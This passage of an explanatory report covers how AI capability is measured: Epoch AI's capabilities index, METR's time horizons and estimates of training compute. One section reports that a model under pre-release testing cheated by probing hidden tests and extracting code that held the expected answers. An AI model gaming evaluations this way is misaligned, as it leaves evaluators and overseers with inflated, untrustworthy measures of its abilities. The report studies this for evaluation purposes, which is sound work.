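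Ho and colleagues also used their capability scores to estimate how quickly training methods improve. They first used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained in one way at several sizes, to estimate how much capability rises with training compute alone. They then calculated how much of the progress at the frontier was not explained by extra compute. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. But the three families gave very different answers, and the full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. The estimate is imprecise because there are too few suitable models.

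### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis calculates its index as a weighted average of benchmark scores, with weights it has chosen itself, rather than using a statistical model of ability. Four benchmarks count for 15% each: they cover long office projects, changes to real software, scientific computing tasks and factual knowledge. The other five count for 5% or 10% each. Readers can easily work out how any result affects the index, since a gain of 10 percentage points on a benchmark with a 15% weight adds 1.5 points.

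This arithmetic gives a percentage point the same value at any score, whereas in Epoch AI's model its value depends on the score. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, going from 45% to 55% requires about 4 more points of capability, while going from 85% to 95% requires about 12. Epoch AI's formula therefore gives more credit for the last few questions on a nearly saturated test, which is justified if those questions are harder but not if they are faulty.

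Some benchmarks don't report results as percentages. In the office-project benchmark, judges compare pairs of submissions, and the results are converted into an Elo rating, as in chess. Epoch AI leaves out Elo-rated benchmarks because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. Dividing by a smaller number would make the benchmark affect the index more, even if its official weight stayed the same.

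A weighted average also can't link old results to new ones when the benchmarks change, which they often do. Version 4.0 replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered, as *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reported. In June 2026, GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, had the largest weight at 20% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but version 5.0.1 doesn't include it. In November, Raschka (2026) updated a gallery of models to version 5.0 in *AA Intelligence Index* and marked models without a new total "N/A", even if they had a score under the previous version. Epoch AI's method can keep such models on the scale through the benchmarks they share with other models.

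The average is more useful to someone who knows what they want a model to do. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for particular professions, with weights that reflect how often each ability comes up in the work. A test of completing tasks across business software makes up 35% of the strategy and operations index but 5% of the law index. Epoch AI's general index gives more influence to benchmarks that separate models well, regardless of how useful the skills they test are. It assumes that one underlying ability explains most of the differences in models' scores.

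### Problems with a single number

A model's general score doesn't fully predict how it ranks in a particular field. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, but Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software, mathematics and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A software score of 167 means that the model does as well on software benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 167.

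Ho and colleagues checked how well one capability number per model accounted for the scores in their data. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 25 it explained 71%. This is a good result for such a simple model, though the same scores had helped to set the capability numbers. Claude models tended to do better than predicted at fixing software bugs and worse on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

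Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and the science questions in GPQA nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore replaces the single capability with four: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. This version predicted withheld scores much better than a single number did.

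But the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs, and at first repeated runs of their program produced different sets of abilities. To get one answer, they had to add assumptions, for example that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs ranked the human groups differently from the other six. The available data are enough to determine a single number, although it leaves out real differences.

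The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. In early 2026, GLM-4.7 was the leading open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index. In Epoch AI's September data, it scored 143.9, behind the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 at 146.5. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without changing the questions. Epoch AI says it looks for varied, economically valuable and widely used benchmarks. When it launched the index, it also planned to let users choose their own benchmarks, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

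New data can also change a model's score long after its release, so a quoted index score is hard to interpret without the date it was looked up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 142.5 at its best setting in an early version of the index and 146.9 by September 2026, a change equal to almost four months of progress at the current rate. This may be partly because Epoch AI used to rate each setting of a model separately and now combines the model's best score on each benchmark. The new method avoids penalising a model for its weaker settings, but it gives a small advantage to models that testers have run in many ways.

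Some of the data come from developers, who report results selectively, so Epoch AI also runs many tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores. These steps help less when developers train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, because those models score high whoever runs the test. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may therefore overestimate some models.

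People also misread index scores by comparing them as percentages. DeLong's *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* discusses a claim that the top model's advantage on the index had shrunk from 26% to 6%, and what that would mean for competition between AI companies. These percentages are meaningless because the index's zero point is arbitrary. A model at 166 is 6% ahead of one at 156, but if Epoch AI had set its anchors at 30 and 50, the same two models would score 66 and 56, and the gap would be 18%.

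Differences in points are safer, though people dispute these too. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ and argues that the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions. A differently shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, which could make progress seem to speed up or slow down. METR's time horizon, which doesn't use Epoch AI's scale, also shows faster progress since 2024, and this makes the finding more convincing.

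To make its index scores easier to interpret, Epoch AI converts them into expected scores on familiar benchmarks. It also relates them to METR's time horizon. When the index launched, the time horizon roughly doubled with each 5-point gain.

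## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is measured in the time a skilled person needs to do a task. This is a more familiar unit than a point on Epoch AI's index, which has no meaning outside the index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

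METR starts with a collection of tasks, which numbered 170 in the first version. They came from RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems), HCAST (a larger set of software tasks) and 66 short tasks that METR wrote for the purpose. Nearly all involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. Each task also has to be a single piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its results, explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task resembles repairing a complicated program in which each fix exposes another fault.

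METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

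METR then picks a scaffold for each model using a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six times on every task in the main set. These runs, about 1,000 in total, should take a day, but METR usually needs at least one or two weeks because test environments break and staff have to review suspicious runs.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

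chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon (the value of *t* at which its chance of success is 50%) and *b* is the slope. This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The logarithm is to base 2, so each doubling of *t* adds one, whether from one hour to two or from two to four.

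Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. On a 16-hour task it is about 23%. The 80% horizon is *d* doublings shorter than four hours, where 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6*d*)) equals 0.8. This gives a *d* of about 2.3 and an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes. The same model's 99% horizon would be just over a minute, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

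### What a ten-hour horizon means

A ten-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model can work unattended, as people often assume. When an agent succeeds, it usually takes a fraction of the human time, partly because it can write a program in one go and has less to look up. METR doesn't report how long the agents take, since that depends heavily on the provider and the setup. If an agent ran all night on a job that takes a person 20 minutes, that would not lengthen its horizon.

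The person in the comparison is also new to the work. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as something a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

A model's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length, even at the length where it averages 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the first set of tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

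### Results from 2025 and 2026

The March 2025 paper covered models going back to 2019. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had doubled about every seven months, and an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (which rises to infinity at a fixed date). People still cite the seven-month figure, although it describes a period that has ended.

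In January 2026, METR released a revised version called Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on. The new version has 228 tasks, and the number that should take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows how the estimates for some models changed, in minutes, with METR's 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

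| Model | First version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The new estimates mostly fall inside the old intervals, but they changed the trend. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the difference mainly to the new tasks, which probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks passed METR's quality checks.

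METR changed its testing software at the same time and checked whether this affected the results. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, whose scaffold seems to have suited them. On the new tasks, each of the three models that METR tested with both versions had nearly the same time horizon with either one. For o3, the horizons were 116 and 119 minutes.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, then corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at around 16 hours and noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. It would have been hard to distinguish a model with a true horizon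 of 16 hours from one with a horizon of 40 hours.

METR responded with longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about Time Horizon 1.1, had already estimated growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. METR's figure showed no sign of this by November 2026.

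The chart has always been an incomplete record of the best models. METR publishes estimates for public models when it trusts the results, but it doesn't have the staff to test every model. In May 2026, it had no estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

### Why the intervals widen

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. Short tasks help little in measuring a strong model. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon should pass 92% of one-hour tasks, and a model with a 64-hour horizon should pass 97%. A few faulty tasks could hide that difference. On 32-hour tasks, the same two models should score 35% and 65%, a difference that is easy to see with enough such tasks, but METR had few. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new task set as nearly saturated.

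METR calculates its intervals much as Epoch AI used to, by refitting the curve many times to random draws of tasks and runs. When a strong model has failed only a handful of tasks, some draws leave out most of the failures and produce a very long horizon, which pushes up the top of the interval. For Opus 4.6, the upper end was more than five times the central estimate, while the lower end was a bit less than half of it. Adding long tasks to the test helps narrow the interval. Between the two versions of the test, the upper end for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

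Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 had measured human completion times, and METR used estimates for the other 26. METR's confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, but not for errors in the human times. If METR's experts estimated 20 hours for tasks that really take 10, the horizons of the best models would be too long by up to a factor of two.

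Timing more people is expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that several researcher-years went into the human timings for HCAST and RE-Bench, which are still incomplete. If horizons keep doubling every few months, the tasks people must be timed on will have to double in length at the same rate.

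### Runs in which the model cheats

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests checked. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR warned that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. METR also thinks the wording of the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

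The way a tester counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts several four-hour tasks, and on each one it succeeds honestly twice, fails twice and cheats twice. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 33% and, with a slope of 0.6, a horizon of a little under two hours. Counting it as success gives 67% and about nine hours, and excluding those runs gives 50% and four hours. None of these is obviously correct. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do.

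### Tidy tasks

Most criticism of the time horizon is about what the tasks leave out. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure is almost no help in judging whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Much of the evidence comes from METR's own paper, which lists ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. Because a program has to score the result, the tasks leave little room for value judgements. None requires the model to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and in few does a mistake have severe consequences.

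In METR's original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR graded everything they produced instead of running automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to accept.

METR accepts that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do an eight-hour working day, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. It defends the trend with a study of other fields, which found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a ten-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only minutes in other work. If messiness divides every model's horizon by the same number, the doubling time stays the same and the critics are right only about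 the length of the horizons. But if models improve faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones, the trend is misleading too. Reinforcement learning gives a good reason to expect this, since it favours tidy tasks.

The November 2026 report tested this by adding tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On evaluation design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier the work was clearly below it. So models are improving here as well, but a few verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling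 time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR measure, the "expenditure horizon", which needs no pass mark. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, much of it on ideas that fail. Six AI models then worked on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1% and 1.5%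 faster, respectively, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

These are small amounts for models that could already do many hours of ordinary software work. But METR considers the human cost very uncertain, the contest is a single task that volunteers had been refining for almost two years, and stronger models have come out since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on evidence from inside the company instead of relying on set tasks.

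### The people behind the timings

Witkin also objects that METR's human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group. Most of the people METR hired went to one of the world's top 100 universities. Their background matters less if the aim is to compare models with skilled professionals, but the group's small size is a weakness, especially on long tasks.

The way METR times people also biases the results, in both directions. According to the emptysqua.re review, people in the original study failed if they had not finished after eight hours, and METR used only the successful times. If three people finish a task in six hours and three others run out of time, METR records the task as taking six hours, although a typical person would need longer. This makes a model's horizon look too short. But people unfamiliar with a project work slowly, and METR thinks its figures probably overestimate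 how long an expert would take. This makes the horizon look too long when the model is compared with an experienced employee.

Having few tasks also makes the measure easier to influence. *How to game the METR plot*, a post about the original tasks, argues that only six of them fell between two and four hours, and that most of these came from cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests. The post doesn't prove that any company did so, and Time Horizon 1.1 has more tasks. Still, a change at one point on the scale should not be assumed to reflect a general trend.

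### Half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the alarm over the Claude Mythos Preview result by pointing out that a 50% success rate is a low bar. An employee who failed at half of their assignments would not keep the job for long. Marcus added that METR's tasks could still distinguish between strong models if METR required 80% or 95% success.

METR also publishes 80% horizons. For Claude Mythos Preview, this was about four hours, a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR argues that much higher success rates are impractical to measure. The 99% horizon in the earlier example was about a minute, so METR would need many very short tasks, and a single broken one could distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. This is a reasonable guess for its own tasks. Even if it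 is correct, the shared growth rate is of little help to a user who needs 99% reliability if that horizon starts at a minute.

### What happens inside the companies

The most serious challenge comes from data on how AI companies use their own models. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for failures caused by ambiguous requests, impossible tasks or faulty tools. Naam calculates that METR-style estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

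Not all of this gap counts against METR. METR did not measure the longer figures, which Naam calculated by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons. The longest 80% horizon in the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though it is for another company's model. METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field might work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If OpenAI's task lengths assume a researcher who knows the code, the gaps could shrink from 33 and 41 times to about three or four. That would still be a large difference, and the obvious explanation is that real work is messier.

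Naam also argues that horizons at OpenAI are growing much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. This claim matters more than the first, because fast growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap. OpenAI's own figures are mixed. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

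We can put these figures into METR's formula, treating the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks. The 50% horizon then rises from a little under an hour in March to about two hours and 20 minutes in October. It doubles roughly every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the original paper's seven. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. Both 80% figures are rough because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation, but they agree with Naam's finding of slow growth at that level.

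The apparent contradiction arises because the curve became flatter. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown together on METR's tasks, but apparently not at OpenAI. The 80% figure matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

Usage data can understate how much agents improve, though. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and they may give a better agent harder work of the same length. Its success rate would then rise more slowly than its ability. Success also varies with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. If researchers delegate more of this coding work, the overall rate could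 fall even if the agents improve at both types.

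## Estimating training compute and building the databases

Anyone with an account can test what a model can do, but no test directly measures how much computation went into training it, so outsiders have to work this out from whatever documents they can find. The main public collection of these figures is Epoch AI's database of AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, 1,429 of the database's 3,731 entries (38%) include a figure for training compute.

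### What goes into the database

A model qualifies if reliable documents show that it exists, that it learns from data, and that someone trained it. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives the example of the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first machines to learn with artificial neurons, which qualifies even though no paper describes it individually. A theoretical work on similar systems does not qualify, because nobody trained a model for it.

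About 30% of the entries also count as notable. A model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best result of its time on a recognised benchmark, or comparable historical importance. It also qualifies if its training cost exceeds $1 million or 1% of that of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff may add others at their discretion.

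These definitions vary between Epoch AI's pages. Another page sets the citation threshold at 1,000 and defines a frontier model as one that was in the top 10 by training compute when it was released, while the list of database fields uses the top 5. Anyone who counts notable or frontier models needs to say which definition they used.

Epoch AI finds new models through a weekly automated web search and by following the news and the leading companies. It tries to add the most prominent releases within days, but others can take months. The compute figure may be added even later, as Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains, so the last few months of any graph made from the data are likely to change. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010. For 2026, Epoch AI (2026) planned to concentrate on the leading companies and give less attention to others.

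Each entry has fields for the developer, release date, model size, training data, chips and other details, but many are empty. Epoch AI has the number of chips for 23% of models, the training time for 15% and a measure of how efficiently the chips ran for 2%. Notes on 45% of the entries give the evidence or arithmetic behind a figure, so readers can repeat the calculation and disagree with it.

These notes matter because Epoch AI has published little about its checks. In *Data on AI Models* (2025), it promises to describe how it audits accuracy, but the page on updates covers only new entries, citation counts and files. It does give an error rate for one field, the number format used in training, which a language model fills in. On a test set of 192 models, 4% of the answers were wrong.

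### The developer's own figure

The most reliable figure is one that the developer publishes. Inflection AI, for example, reported about 10^25 FLOP when it announced Inflection-2. Even published figures can be hard to compare, because some developers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts them as two. The same training run could therefore appear as 10^25 or 2×10^25.

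Sometimes a developer discloses a model's training compute only relative to another model's. Inflection said its next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI had only its own estimate for GPT-4, 2.1×10^25 FLOP, which implied 8.4×10^24 for Inflection-2.5. It instead entered 10^25, the figure for Inflection-2, assuming that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute because it beat Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks. The assumption is weak because better training methods could also explain the improvement, and it raised the estimate from just below 10^25 to exactly that level.

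### Counting the operations

If the developer gives no total, Epoch AI prefers to calculate one from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a short piece of text, and then adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as many operations, which makes six per parameter for every token:

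training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

If the model goes through the data more than once, each pass counts.

Epoch AI's example of a well-documented model is Llama 2-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (7×10^10) × (2×10^12), or 8.4×10^23 FLOP. The same method gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP for the later Llama 3.1-405B, about 45 times as much. Anyone who downloads these models can count their parameters, but has to rely on Meta for the number of training tokens.

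The formula is approximate and can be noticeably wrong for small models. For the original transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0×10^18 FLOP. The formula, with 210 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives about 9.5×10^18, or 36% more. Most of the excess comes from counting the 62 million parameters in the tables that convert words into lists of numbers, which the model only has to look up.

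Counting every parameter makes the shortcut overestimate the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model consists partly of separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. The correct calculation uses the 50 billion active parameters and gives 6×10^24 FLOP, whereas using all trillion gives 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which is 20 times too high.

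### Chips, time and utilisation

The other direct method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is usually 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips.

Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI said that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the work that 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips would do in one day. A V100 can perform up to 125 trillion operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With utilisation at 30%, the calculation is

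2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25×10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

OpenAI supplied only the first of these numbers. Epoch AI assumed the utilisation, and also assumed that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers, which determines the chip's peak speed. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35×10^22.

For Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI can use both methods. Meta reported using 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which have a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, this gives 7.7×10^23 FLOP, 8% less than the formula's result. The close agreement suggests the estimate is sound because the two calculations use different facts, although Meta supplied the facts for both.

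Less complete reports leave more room for error. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, states that it was trained for a week on one V100 but omits the precision of the arithmetic, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. Compute is even harder to estimate for closed models. For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it derived a range of 1.1×10^25 to 10^26 FLOP from comments by Anthropic suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars.

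### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When a company reveals almost nothing, Epoch AI may estimate a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each available benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows. If the curve reaches 80% at 2×10^25 FLOP, a model of unknown compute that scores 80% gets an estimate of 2×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's final estimate is the median across these benchmarks.

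The method assumes that the new model's developer got about as much ability out of each operation as the developers of the known models did. But training methods become about six times more efficient each year, by Ho and colleagues' central estimate, so a compute estimate based on models a year older could be several times too high. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by using only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others, or to reasoning models, which also use a lot of computation when they answer.

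To check the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of models for which it was known and tried to recover it from their scores.

| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 |

On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That is good for a method that needs no information about training, but the error put Qwen-2.5 72B on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP. The test also relied on models whose developers publish training details. Outsiders can't check whether the method works equally well on closed models, for which the estimates are most needed.

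Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores are useless for studying how those scores depend on compute. If a researcher plots the models' scores against their estimated compute, the points will fall near a smooth curve because Epoch AI used that curve to make the estimates. The estimates also hide differences in efficiency, since a company that matched its rivals' scores with a fifth of the compute would get the same estimate as they did. Epoch AI therefore tells users to exclude these models from such analyses and records the estimation method in a separate field so that users can identify them.

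A new model does not necessarily use more compute than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Continuing that trend would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP for its main training stage, but GPT-5 reversed it.

### How far off an estimate may be

Epoch AI labels entries "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have referred to 90% confidence intervals since June 2024. Nine times out of ten, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of a Confident estimate, 10 of a Likely one and 31 of a Speculative one. An estimate is still Confident if only the utilisation rate is unreported. The estimate for MedBERT is Likely, and the one for GPT-4 is Speculative.

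These factors matter most near a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, which the EU's AI Act uses. The table shows what each label would mean for an estimate of 2×10^25 FLOP. The chances assume that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Label | 90% range (FLOP) | Chance that the model is above 10^25 | Lowest estimate with its whole range at or above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 6.7×10^24 to 6×10^25 | 85% | 3×10^25 |
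| Likely | 2×10^24 to 2×10^26 | 69% | 10^26 |
| Speculative | 6.5×10^23 to 6.2×10^26 | 63% | 3.1×10^26 |

An estimate of 2×10^25 FLOP that is accurate only to within a factor of 10 therefore can't establish whether the model is above 10^25. Even a Confident estimate leaves some doubt. A 69% chance that a model is above the threshold may be enough reason for a regulator to ask the company for its figure, but it is a poor basis for deciding that the law applies.

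The labels are also crude, because a single label covers a model's compute, parameters and dataset size and reflects whichever is least certain. This is usually the compute, but a model with a well-documented compute figure could get a low label because its dataset size is uncertain.

### What the simple formula misses

Multiplying parameters by tokens works best for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. Developers then train the model further, increasingly with reinforcement learning, which uses compute both when the model generates attempts and when it learns from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more.

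Suppose a company pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6×10^24 FLOP. During reinforcement learning, the model generates another 10 trillion tokens, and the company trains it on half of them. Generating the tokens adds 2×10^24 FLOP and training on them adds 3×10^24, for a total of 1.1×10^25. An outsider who knew only about the pretraining would estimate this model's training compute at well below 10^25 FLOP.

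Epoch AI intends its compute figures to cover all training, but outsiders rarely know how many attempts a model made. Only 7% of the database's entries have a figure for fine-tuning compute, which covers later training of an existing model. A copy of the data on DataHub also has a separate field for all training after pretraining.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, raises a different problem because the formula does not count the compute used to generate the training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 3×10^23 FLOP. If a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters generated those tokens, that step took 2×10^24 FLOP, almost seven times as much, not including the teacher's own training. The same problem applies to other synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written.

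An estimate of how much compute went into producing a model's abilities should include the teacher model's compute, but a comparison of training costs may leave it out. Epoch AI counts the training of an earlier model if the new one is built on top of it, but its estimation rules don't mention distillation or synthetic data.

These gaps have already limited how people can use the database. The LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* compared Epoch AI's compute figures with METR's time horizons. The poster later commented that the data was no longer relevant, because reasoning models had changed the relationship and Epoch AI had no accurate figures for recent closed models.

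Even exact compute figures would miss improvements in efficiency. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes comparing developers by how well their pretrained models predict unseen text, which reflects such improvements. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that this measure covers only pretraining and that the scores depend on each company's data and how it splits text into tokens.

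### The search for models above 10^25 FLOP

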